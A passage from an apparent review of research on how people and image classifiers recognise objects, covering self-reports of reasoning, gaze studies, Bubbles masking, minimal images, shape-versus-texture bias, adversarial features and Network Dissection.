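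Both scores apply to ordinary words, so even the most visual text is a symbolic-level explanation. The contrast is between concepts for how a thing looks, such as "stripes" in Harnad's formula for the zebra, and concepts for what kind of thing it is, such as "horse" in the same formula.

The researchers then measured the quality of the explanations, again in two ways. Two experts in computer vision rated from 1 to 7 how well each text would teach a beginner to classify the image. Another 124 people read the texts without the pictures or labels and tried to guess the label. The two kinds of wording had opposite effects, as these correlations across the 62 participants show (0 would mean no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one):

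| | Rated value for teaching | Correct guesses of the label |
|---|---|---|
| More visual wording | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| More conceptual wording | −0.42 | 0.31 |

Participants' wording was also related to how they looked at the picture. A clustering program divided them into 47 whose gaze ranged widely over the picture and 15 who kept to the main object. The wide-ranging group used more visual wording, and their texts received an average teaching rating of 4.4, compared with 3.7 for the focused group. The focused group used more conceptual wording, and readers correctly guessed the label from 63% of their texts, compared with 53% for the wide-ranging group. Qi and colleagues report that, with the other factors in the analysis set aside, gaze group was associated with 13% of the variation in visual wording, 8% in conceptual wording, 14% in teaching ratings and 23% in correct guesses.

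People also used more visual words for natural objects and more conceptual words for manufactured ones, with effect sizes of 73% and 54%. This suggests that a person's style is flexible, so someone who explains a lemon by its colour and shape may explain a sofa as a kind of seat. These effect sizes are not strictly comparable with the ones for gaze, because they come from comparing the same people across pictures rather than different people.

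The result for teaching is weaker than it seems because nobody used the texts to teach anyone. Experts were told to judge whether a text could teach a beginner through the image's visual features, which favoured visual wording. The guessing test is better because it measures what readers could do with the text, but a text can score well by helping only readers who already know the object. For example, "an African relative of the horse" is enough for anyone who has heard of zebras but wouldn't help a child who hasn't. The researchers also didn't assign participants to a style, so some other difference between participants could explain both their wording and their scores. Gaze still helped to predict both scores after the researchers allowed for some of these differences, namely English proficiency and performance on tests of memory, attention and planning.

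In the second paper, the same participants had named the photographs aloud as quickly as they could before explaining them. Their gaze ranged much more widely when they explained than when they named, and a person's gaze pattern in one task did not predict their pattern in the other. Focused lookers also named the pictures a little faster, in about 945 milliseconds compared with 1,015 for the others. Participants seem to have looked at the picture again to find material for their explanations. Someone who mentions a zebra's hooves may not have looked directly at them when recognising the animal, though they could have seen them in their peripheral vision.

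Qi and colleagues also compared the gaze records with heatmaps for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Two of the three heatmap methods, RISE and a corrected version of it, hide random parts of the picture and record how the classifier's answer changes. The third, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly small changes in a layer's activity would affect the score for the label. All the heatmaps resembled people's gaze during explanation more than their gaze during naming, and they most closely matched the gaze of the wide-ranging group. RISE matched people's gaze better than Grad-CAM did, and the researchers connect this difference with people's preference for explanations that cite observable causes.

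Hand-drawn outlines of the object matched human gaze about as well as RISE did, and better than Grad-CAM. Only the corrected version of RISE beat the outlines. A heatmap can therefore achieve most of its resemblance to gaze just by marking where the animal is, which may explain much of this result. In any case, comparing heatmaps with gaze tests their plausibility, not their faithfulness to the classifier.

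### Teaching a skill that has no vocabulary

Everyone in that experiment already had words for zebras and sofas. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, removed this advantage by using "digital embryos", grey computer-generated objects that nobody has names for. The objects belonged to two categories, P and Q, which differed subtly in overall shape. The researchers never told participants what to look for. Participants learned by guessing and then finding out whether they were right, much as a radiologist learns from labelled scans. They began at chance and needed an average of 19 blocks of 40 trials, spread over about 16 days, to become reliable.

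The newly trained experts then classified more shapes and wrote an explanation of each decision, knowing that other people would have to use it. In the main comparison, four novices classified the same shapes, seeing each one between a labelled example of P and a labelled example of Q. With no further help, the novices performed at chance. With the experts' explanations, they did modestly but significantly better. They did better still with only the experts' answers, and adding the explanations to the answers brought no further gain. When Hegdé and Bart told the novices that the same material came from other novices, performance fell back to chance.

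Explanations that pointed to one place on the shape tended to help more than general descriptions. "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q" led novices to the right answer 78% of the time, whereas "P is smooth, dark and curvy" led them to it 0% of the time. Hegdé and Bart's examples call for some caution, though. In two of the three cases where they list a general description as unhelpful, the expert had chosen the wrong category, so the explanation would not be expected to lead novices to the right one.

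Two of the helpful explanations also contradict each other, since one puts the dark shadow on the neck of P and the other puts it on the neck of Q. Perhaps the novices benefited mainly from learning where to look, and worked out the rest by comparing the neck with the labelled examples on either side. If so, pointing to the neck on the screen might have helped them as much.

Neither the experts nor the novices could tell in advance which explanations would work. The experts rated their own explanations highly whether or not they helped, and the novices' ratings were no better as a guide. The expert who wrote "P is smooth, dark and curvy" gave it 84 out of 100 for how well it accounted for the decision. Novices gave the same sentence 99 for how understandable it was, then got the shape wrong every time. They understood the words but did not know how smooth a shape had to be to count as smooth,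 or what to compare it with.

With so few novices, the size of any of these effects is uncertain. The shapes are also an extreme case. Hegdé and Bart point out that their experts may have known why they chose an answer but lacked the words to explain it.

Chicken sexing is the usual example of a skill that experts cannot describe. Professionals sort day-old chicks very quickly, and beginners traditionally need long practice to approach their performance. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) worked with a very experienced sexer to find out how to tell males from females in the difficult cases. They wrote a short instruction on where to find one small structure and how to judge its shape. The structure bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Novices judged 18 photographs before and after reading the instruction, and their accuracy rose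 from about 60% to 84%. Professionals judged about 72% of the same photographs correctly.

Photographs are easier than live chicks in one respect, because somebody has already held the bird still and exposed the right spot. The novices would not have been ready to work with live birds. Even so, a few words had conveyed the visual part of the skill. It helped that this part depended on one feature in one place, that ordinary words could describe the contrast in shape, and that the researchers had investigated what the feature was. An expert asked for a reason after each chick might have said something closer to "smooth, dark and curvy". The digital embryos, which differed in overall shape, may have had no such feature to find.

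Many everyday objects are more like the chicks, since people have many words for their parts. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway (1984) asked people to list the attributes of categories at different levels of generality. Parts such as legs and seats dominated the lists at the basic level, the level people normally use to name things ("chair", not "furniture" or "kitchen chair"). People named few parts for broad categories like furniture. Narrower categories, such as different kinds of chair, tended to share their parts and differ in other attributes.

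Parts are useful in explanations because they have both an appearance and a function. A listener can see a chair's legs and also knows what they are for. But parts don't help to tell a zebra from a horse, because the two animals have the same parts.

### Plausible reasons

An explanation can help a listener and still be wrong about how the speaker reached the answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for doubting people's accounts of how they reached an answer. Its title alludes to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had argued that people know more than they can tell, for example when they make fine distinctions without being able to say how. Nisbett and Wilson added that people also tell more than they can know about how they reach their answers.

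Nisbett and Wilson thought perception was the easy part of their argument, since it would be absurd to ask someone how far they had relied on converging lines when judging a distance. Most people, asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson were more interested in choices and judgements, because people explain these fluently. They proposed that people don't observe the process in these cases either, but work out what could plausibly have caused such a response and report that.

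In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, seeing the related word pair beforehand doubled the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

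People could also report an influence where none was detectable. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

The best evidence that such reports come from general theories is that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted influences very like those its participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson expected a self-report to be accurate when the real influence was conspicuous and also a plausible cause. They acknowledged that some participants may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that their studies could not show that people would be wrong under better conditions, such as when interrupted in the middle of the process. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be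 wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no more accurate than the participants' reports.

On this account, "because of the stripes" should often be correct, since stripes are conspicuous and an obvious sign of a zebra. But a person who had never seen the photograph would give the same reason, so a correct answer is no evidence that the speaker observed anything in her own mind. If the dry grass in the photograph had made the difference, she would probably still have mentioned the stripes.

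The stocking study compares groups, so it cannot show which shoppers were wrong about their own choice. A later method, "choice blindness", can identify such errors in individuals. Hall, Johansson and colleagues introduced it in 2005. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they complained that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness but had not led to an experimental programme, and they offered choice blindness as a remedy.

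In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting what they said in interviews afterwards. They were no better at detecting swaps when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar.

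Most participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap rated the reasons given after a swap as being as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman cited a liking for dark hair. Others showed traces of the real choice because they fitted only the original face, as when a participant praised a smile while looking at a photograph of a solemn woman.

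Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary reasons are made up in the same way, since nothing distinguished them from the invented ones. The experiment can't establish this, especially for recognition. Participants judged which of two strangers was more attractive, a question with no factual answer and little at stake for them. Someone who said "zebra" and was then handed a picture of a horse would probably object. Still, in recognition too, the detail and confidence with which people give a reason are poor signs of whether it played any part in their answer.

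### When people can report their own thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many inaccurate reports came from poorly chosen questions. In their account, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are currently attending to, and can report with less certainty what they can retrieve soon afterwards. If an experimenter asks about something that never entered short-term memory, people have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

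Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report intermediate results such as 315, which is 7 times 45, while someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 without any intermediate results to report. With practice, the steps of a task become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so people can no longer report them.

Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended asking people to think aloud as they work, or asking them immediately afterwards about one particular occasion. Questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" lead people to theorise, and "Did you use this method?" suggests an answer. They found support in a 1931 experiment that sceptics liked to cite, in which people received a hint while solving a problem. Everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step remembered the hint, while those who described a single step did not.

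This is a good defence of verbal reports about slow thinking, but not of reports about recognition at a glance. Ericsson and Simon say that direct recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves none of its intermediate stages in short-term memory, so nobody can report them. Nisbett and Wilson agree with them on this point. When the birdwatcher was a beginner with a field guide, she could report the steps she took, but now she can report only the result.

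They also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Thinking aloud may slow people down a little but should not change how they do the task. Explaining can change how they do it, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. The wider gaze of people explaining photographs fits this prediction.

Describing a face may make it harder to recognise. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a film of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Of those who described the face, 38% later picked the right man from eight photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

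In 2014 Alogna and colleagues published a Registered Replication Report, in which about thirty laboratories repeated the experiment using a procedure and analysis they had committed to in advance. When people described the face 20 minutes after the film and saw the photographs soon afterwards, the description lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. When they described it straight after the film and then waited 20 minutes for the photographs, it lowered them by 4 points. The effect exists, but it is smaller than the first study suggested and depends heavily on timing.

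It also concerns a task for which words are badly suited. The witness must tell one man from seven others who fit much the same description, and "short brown hair, thin lips" is not enough to single him out. Describing a zebra's stripes is unlikely to make someone worse at telling it from a horse. The risk is greater for experts whose categories have no good vocabulary. Hegdé and Bart warn that if an expert relies on overall shape, asking for explanations in terms of local details could make the explanations misleading and the expert less accurate.

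### What listeners think they understand

People rarely press each other for better explanations of what they see, perhaps partly because they think they already know how other people do it. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked 400 people recruited online how well they understood the way a radiologist, or an algorithm, examines MRI scans to diagnose a disease. On a scale from 1 to 7, those asked about the radiologist gave an average rating of 4.7, and those asked about the algorithm gave 3.2. Other participants had to write out the process in detail before rating their understanding, and they averaged 2.9 for the radiologist and 2.6 for the algorithm. Explaining the process first thus reduced the radiologist's apparent advantage from 1.5 points to 0.3.

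Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would do the task themselves and assume that the radiologist does the same. To test this, they asked some participants to write first about how they differed from the radiologist. Trying to explain the diagnosis lowered the other participants' ratings of their own understanding by 1.1 points. Ratings fell by only 0.4 among those who had written about the differences, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. The writing exercise made no significant difference when the algorithm made the diagnosis.

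These are ratings of understanding, not tests of it, so they cannot show how much anyone knew about radiology. But they suggest why a human explanation may satisfy people more easily than a machine's, which matters for the dispute over double standards. If a friend says "because it has stripes", the listener fills in the rest from her own experience of zebras. She may do the same when a specialist explains a scan, although she has no experience of reading scans.

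### Reports and evidence

Experiments can measure how much of what people know about a category they put into words. Ericsson and Simon describe one from the mid-1970s in which people learned a new category, wrote down a rule for it in about eight words, and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again, using only what they had written. People who had never seen the original task also sorted the items using these rules. The learners' second attempt agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempt. Evidently, the learners had known something the week before that they had not written down, or the items had prompted their memory. But all the sortings agreed fairly closely, so even short rules contained most of what the learners knew.

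Human explanations of recognition are symbolic in that people express them in words for parts, surface properties and kinds, choose the words to suit the object, and often produce explanations that others can use. The symbolic account describes these explanations much better than it describes the process of recognition. Critics and defenders of verbal reports agree that people cannot observe the steps of their own fast recognition, and people look at a picture differently once they have to explain it. There is good reason to treat an explanation as a record of what happened only when recognition is slow and deliberate, as when a beginner uses a field guide.

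Most of these explanations are better treated as evidence for the label. If a speaker says an animal is a zebra because it has stripes, the listener can check for stripes, regardless of whether the speaker thought of them before or after the word "zebra". But such explanations are a poor guide to the speaker's mistakes. The listener cannot tell from "It has stripes" whether the speaker would have recognised the same animal caked in mud, or called a horse in a striped blanket a zebra.

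## Experiments on which image features people and networks use

Showing someone a zebra caked in mud is a better way to find out whether they would recognise it than asking them. Experimenters can hide, crop, blur or scramble parts of a picture and record whether the answer changes. Subjects don't have to explain their answers, so the same experiment also works on classifiers and pigeons.

### Looking at faces through holes

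Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a method that shows people a picture through randomly placed holes and works out which holes helped. In the same year, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used it on photographs of ten people, each with a neutral and a happy expression. After 45 students had learned the ten faces, one group had to name them, another had to tell men from women, and another had to say whether a face was expressive. Each trial went like this:

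1. A program split a photograph into six layers, from a coarse blur of light and dark to the finest detail. The coarsest layer stayed visible as a background, because an earlier study had found that it did not help people to identify faces.
2. The program covered each of the other five layers with a grey mask and opened soft-edged holes, the "bubbles", at random places. Finer layers got smaller but more numerous holes. It then added together everything that showed through.
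3. The student answered. The program adjusted the number of holes to keep answers about 75% correct.
4. For each place in each layer, the program divided the number of correct answers given when that place was visible by the number of times it had been visible.

A place that makes no difference should score about 0.75. Suppose the left eye showed through in 200 trials and the student answered 180 of them correctly. The eye's score is 0.9, so seeing it probably helped. A patch of cheek with 150 correct answers out of 200 scores 0.75, so seeing it didn't help.

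Students needed an average of 33 holes to name a face, 20 to tell its sex and 15 to judge its expression. They named faces by the eyes, mouth and chin. For telling men from women, only one eye mattered much, and only the coarser outlines of the mouth helped. For expression, they used the mouth and neglected both eyes. The same photograph can therefore need a different explanation depending on the question people are answering. Bellerose, Blais and Fiset (2026) studied the more basic question of whether something is a face at all and found that fine detail around the eyes was the most useful.

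Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a program that compared each partly hidden face with stored pictures and chose the best match. Its map only partly resembled the students' maps, so people were not simply using whatever differed most between the photographs. Xu (2018) describes how the procedure was used on a network trained to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces.

Like a heatmap, a Bubbles map marks places in an image, and the reader has to identify what is there. It also scores each place separately, so if an eye helps only when the mouth is visible too, the map spreads this joint effect over both.

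### The smallest recognisable piece

Cropping can reveal how little of a picture people need to recognise an object. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) started with ten pictures of objects and made each one smaller in steps. For example, they made five 48-by-48-pixel versions of a 50-by-50-pixel picture, four by trimming a corner and one by lowering its resolution. Whenever more than half of the viewers recognised a version, they shrank it again. They stopped at a "minimal image", which most people could recognise although they could recognise none of its five smaller versions.

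Each version needed new viewers, because anyone who had already seen the larger version would have had an unfair advantage. In a lecture, Shimon Ullman said the total was about 15,000 people.

Recognition fell suddenly between one fragment and a slightly smaller version of it. For a fragment of a horse, it fell from 93% of viewers to 3%, and for a fragment of a boat, from 80% to 0%. The main thing missing from the smaller boat fragment was the boat's pointed tip. Ullman said the difference in other pairs was very hard to pinpoint. He inferred that people must use very similar features, since otherwise they would have stopped recognising the object at different steps.

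The average drop in the proportion recognised was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for the computer vision systems of the time. Those systems were also poor at recognising the fragments in the first place. After training on whole aeroplanes, a network did well on new whole aeroplanes but recognised only about 3% or 4% of minimal images of aeroplanes. Training on such fragments raised this to about 60%.

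The comparison of drops was biased against the machines, however, because people had determined where the cropping stopped. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of the viewers. The network's confidence in the right answer then fell by 0.99 on average at the last step. Networks can therefore be as sensitive to a tiny crop as people are, although they are sensitive to different crops. This result doesn't undermine Ullman's inference about people, because a sudden drop in one network's confidence doesn't show that other networks would fail at the same step.

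The boat's tip is easy to name, but few people would give it as their reason for recognising a boat. It usually wouldn't be a good reason either, because a full picture contains many overlapping minimal images, and someone who can see the whole boat can recognise it without the tip.

### Texture and shape

For several years, the standard account of how people and networks differ came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). CNNs are convolutional networks, the type described earlier. The researchers made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted how often the answer matched each, and calculated

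$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

leaving out answers that matched neither. People scored about 96%, while ResNet-50, the classifier from the gaze experiment, scored about 22%. Researchers still use this score, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in the test. The borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape. And when two cues conflict, the one that determines the answer may not be the one a viewer depends on in ordinary pictures.

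The researchers therefore removed one cue at a time. Twenty people and a dozen networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, and the people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the squares, smoothed away fine texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

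| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, the small-scale contours that shuffling 36 squares destroys. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape, so it is unsurprising that shuffling harmed recognition more. It is safer to compare people and networks on the same altered pictures. In that comparison, the difference is much smaller for networks trained with newer methods, and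 CLIP's results are almost the same as people's.

The features a network uses also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. When the same researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did. It relied heavily on colour when they trained it on several sets of medical images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the shape-bias score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also unclear. When people tried to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

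The replacement test presents shape and texture in separate pictures, using objects with a distinctive form, such as an hourglass, and others with a distinctive surface, such as a strawberry. It scores the network by where the right label falls in its full ranking of labels, giving 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49, which is almost neutral. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, showed a preference for shape.

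The two figures for ResNet-50 measure different things, though. The old test measured which cue decides the network's answer when shape and texture conflict, and the new one measures how well a network can use each cue alone. The new result must also depend on how easy the chosen shapes and textures are to recognise. Across the convolutional networks in the study, the top answer was right for 63% of the texture pictures and 46% of the shape pictures. The claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is out of date as a general rule, but nobody has shown that the original result was only an artefact.

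"Shape" can mean either the outlines of the parts or the way the parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested networks on the second, using pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

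Two networks of the same basic design, one trained on category labels and the other on pictures paired with text, had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs (76% and 75%) but scored 24% and 78% on the tile pictures. The best of the 86 networks in the study came close to human performance. Training methods that raise the older shape-bias score made little or no difference here, so a network can rely more on shape than texture and still make little use of how the parts fit together.

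### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks learn from patterns that people don't notice, as well as from visible features such as shape, texture and colour. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

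Take a task with two labels, written as *y* = +1 for "zebra" and *y* = −1 for "horse", and a feature *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. The feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

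A feature that passes the first test but not the second helps to classify ordinary images, even though an invisible change can reverse it.

To show that such features exist, the researchers gave every photograph in a training set a new label chosen at random, and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, most of the new labels are wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, it got 63% right, compared with 95% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

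The features people could see in the training images did not predict the labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations. These evidently contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Preetum Nakkiran later constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned no such patterns, so not every adversarial alteration contains useful ones. But some do, and if a network relied on one of these patterns to answer "cat", it would be false to explain the answer by "whiskers" or "pointed ears".

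### What makes two things alike

Another way to compare people and networks is to ask which things they treat as similar. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used millions of choices in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects. For a network, they found which two of three pictures produced the most similar activity in a late layer, and counted the third as the network's odd one out.

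They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could reproduce the people's choices, and another set for the network's. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and two objects count as similar if they score high on the same ones. A zebra and a horse might both score high on a dimension for animals, while a zebra and a barcode might both score high on one for stripes. Roughly 70 dimensions were enough in each case. Raters looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension and judged whether it concerned meaning, appearance or both. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while the network's mostly concerned appearance.

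Someone who compares three objects has usually recognised them already and can draw on everything they know about them, so this result doesn't show that people recognise a zebra by its meaning. The network had learned only to assign labels. In *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths review earlier attempts to predict from network activity how people judge similarity and category. The most successful attempts adjusted the network's features to better fit human behaviour. This suggests that networks contain much of the information people use but weight it differently.

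### Children, pigeons and the layers of a network

Researchers can also use a network to estimate how abstract a learner's representations are. The network's early layers stay close to the pixels and its later ones are more abstract, so researchers can test which layer best reproduces the learner's choices. Guest and Love (2019) tried this for children and pigeons in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*.

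Young children who learn a name for a new object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour. Guest and Love used 50 sets of three photographs. Each set showed a target object, an object of the same shape and an object of the same colour. They recorded a network's activity in each layer for every photograph, and a simple model of category learning then chose the object whose activity correlated more strongly with the target's. The model preferred colour when it used early layers and switched to shape around layer 13. Children's preference therefore matches the model's choices with later layers, although the simulation used no data from children.

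The pigeons had learned to tell normal from abnormal heart scans. They did best when trained and tested on coloured scans, less well when trained and tested on grey ones, and worst when trained on coloured scans and tested on grey ones. The colours added no information. The model's results followed the same order when it worked from raw pixels, which suggests that the pigeons may have been comparing the scans almost point by point.

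Guest and Love say that this supports their account of the pigeons but doesn't prove it. The support is modest because three conditions have only six possible orders, so a wrong model has a fair chance of matching by luck. The model's bias towards colour also comes partly from its similarity formula, which treats a difference between two coloured pixels as larger than one between two shades of grey.

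A learner that relies on a late layer could still be using features such as the spacing of stripes, without anything that corresponds to the concept "striped". When Guest and Love tested the network on simple striped patches, they found information about the stripes' angle and spacing in every layer. The later layers were best at matching a patch to an identical one elsewhere in the picture.

### The same answer from different features

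Two viewers can agree on almost every label and still use different features, as the two networks in the tile experiment did. Funke and colleagues give a clear example, in which people and a ResNet-50 had to say whether a drawing contained a closed outline among stray open lines. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. It would be natural to conclude that the network had learned what "closed" means.

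But when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black. A second network, which could process only small patches and never a whole outline, still reached nearly 90%. It relied on the loose end of a short line, which usually indicated an open outline in these drawings. The ResNet-50 seems to have used something else, because it did well on some altered drawings that the patch-based network failed on.

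Similar gaps can appear in models that describe pictures in words. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that three such models matched or outperformed people at straightforward object recognition but had great difficulty with most tests of simpler visual abilities. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can name objects correctly without the rest of human vision.

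Whether the features used have names matters for an explanation. "The mouth" is a good short account of how students judged expression, and "the pointed tip" is an equally good one of how they recognised one fragment of a boat. The arrangement of a wolf's parts is harder to put into words, though one can point to it. The patterns in the mislabelled cats have no names, so an explanation would have to describe them by measurements or their effects.

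One name, such as "stripes", can cover several features. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, which would include a zebra's stripes, but the edge of each stripe is also a local contour. A person and a network could therefore both rely on stripes but use different features of them, and so classify a striped sofa differently.

### Limits of altered pictures

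Removing a cue shows whether a viewer needs it, not whether the viewer normally uses it. People lost almost no accuracy on grey photographs, but they may well use colour when it is available and rely on something else when it isn't. Similarly, people who can recognise a zebra without its stripes may still use the stripes when they are present.

Altering an image can also add features to it. Shuffling the squares of a photograph creates new edges, and a network may make errors because of those edges rather than because the shape is lost. People may change their approach when parts of every picture are hidden, although later research on faces suggests that the masks in Bubbles experiments alter normal processing less than many researchers had assumed.

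How people compare with networks also depends on viewing time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people with unlimited time recognised objects just as well in unusual poses as in normal ones, while the networks often failed. When people saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did no better than the networks. Studies with brief and long exposures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people and networks differ.

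Most of these results are averages over many pictures or many viewers. To learn why one person called one photograph a zebra, an experimenter would have to show that person the photograph again without the stripes, and the person would remember the zebra. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't remember earlier images, so researchers can give it the same photograph a thousand times with a different change each time. They can also record what happens inside it.

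## Matching activity inside a network to human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept such as "striped". The first is co-activation, meaning that the unit's activation rises whenever a photograph contains stripes. The second is that the unit has the concept's functional role, so that removing or changing the unit alters what the concept contributes to the prediction. The same conditions apply to larger parts of a network, such as a direction. A car's fuel gauge meets only the first condition, because its needle follows the fuel level but the car runs just as well without it.

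Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Most methods for finding such concepts inside networks test only for co-activation.

### Comparing units with labelled regions

Researchers used to interpret a unit by looking at the pictures that activated it most and deciding what they had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. They assembled pictures in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes, mostly by outlining the exact region. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all the pictures, and marked the positions above that level. They then compared the marked area *M* with the labelled area *L* for each concept, using a score called intersection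 over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

For example, 100 pictures of 10,000 pixels each contain a million pixels. The unit's top 0.5% of activations cover 5,000 of them. If people have labelled 20,000 pixels as "stripes" and 3,000 pixels are in both areas, the two areas together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels. The score is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14.

Bau and colleagues set a very low threshold, calling a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. In this example, an overlap of 1,000 pixels would be enough (1,000 / 24,000 is about 0.042). Four-fifths of the pixels marked by such a "stripes detector" would have no stripes, and it would miss 95% of the striped pixels. But a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels were striped, the score would be only 0.25, because the unit is limited to marking that many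 pixels.

In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people could interpret. Some disagreements were understandable, such as when the program labelled a unit "chequered" and people labelled it "windows".

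The most persuasive result came from a test of whether single units were special. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them. This loses no information, and adjusting the next layer could make the network give exactly the same answers as before. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. If the low threshold alone had produced the matches, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the units.

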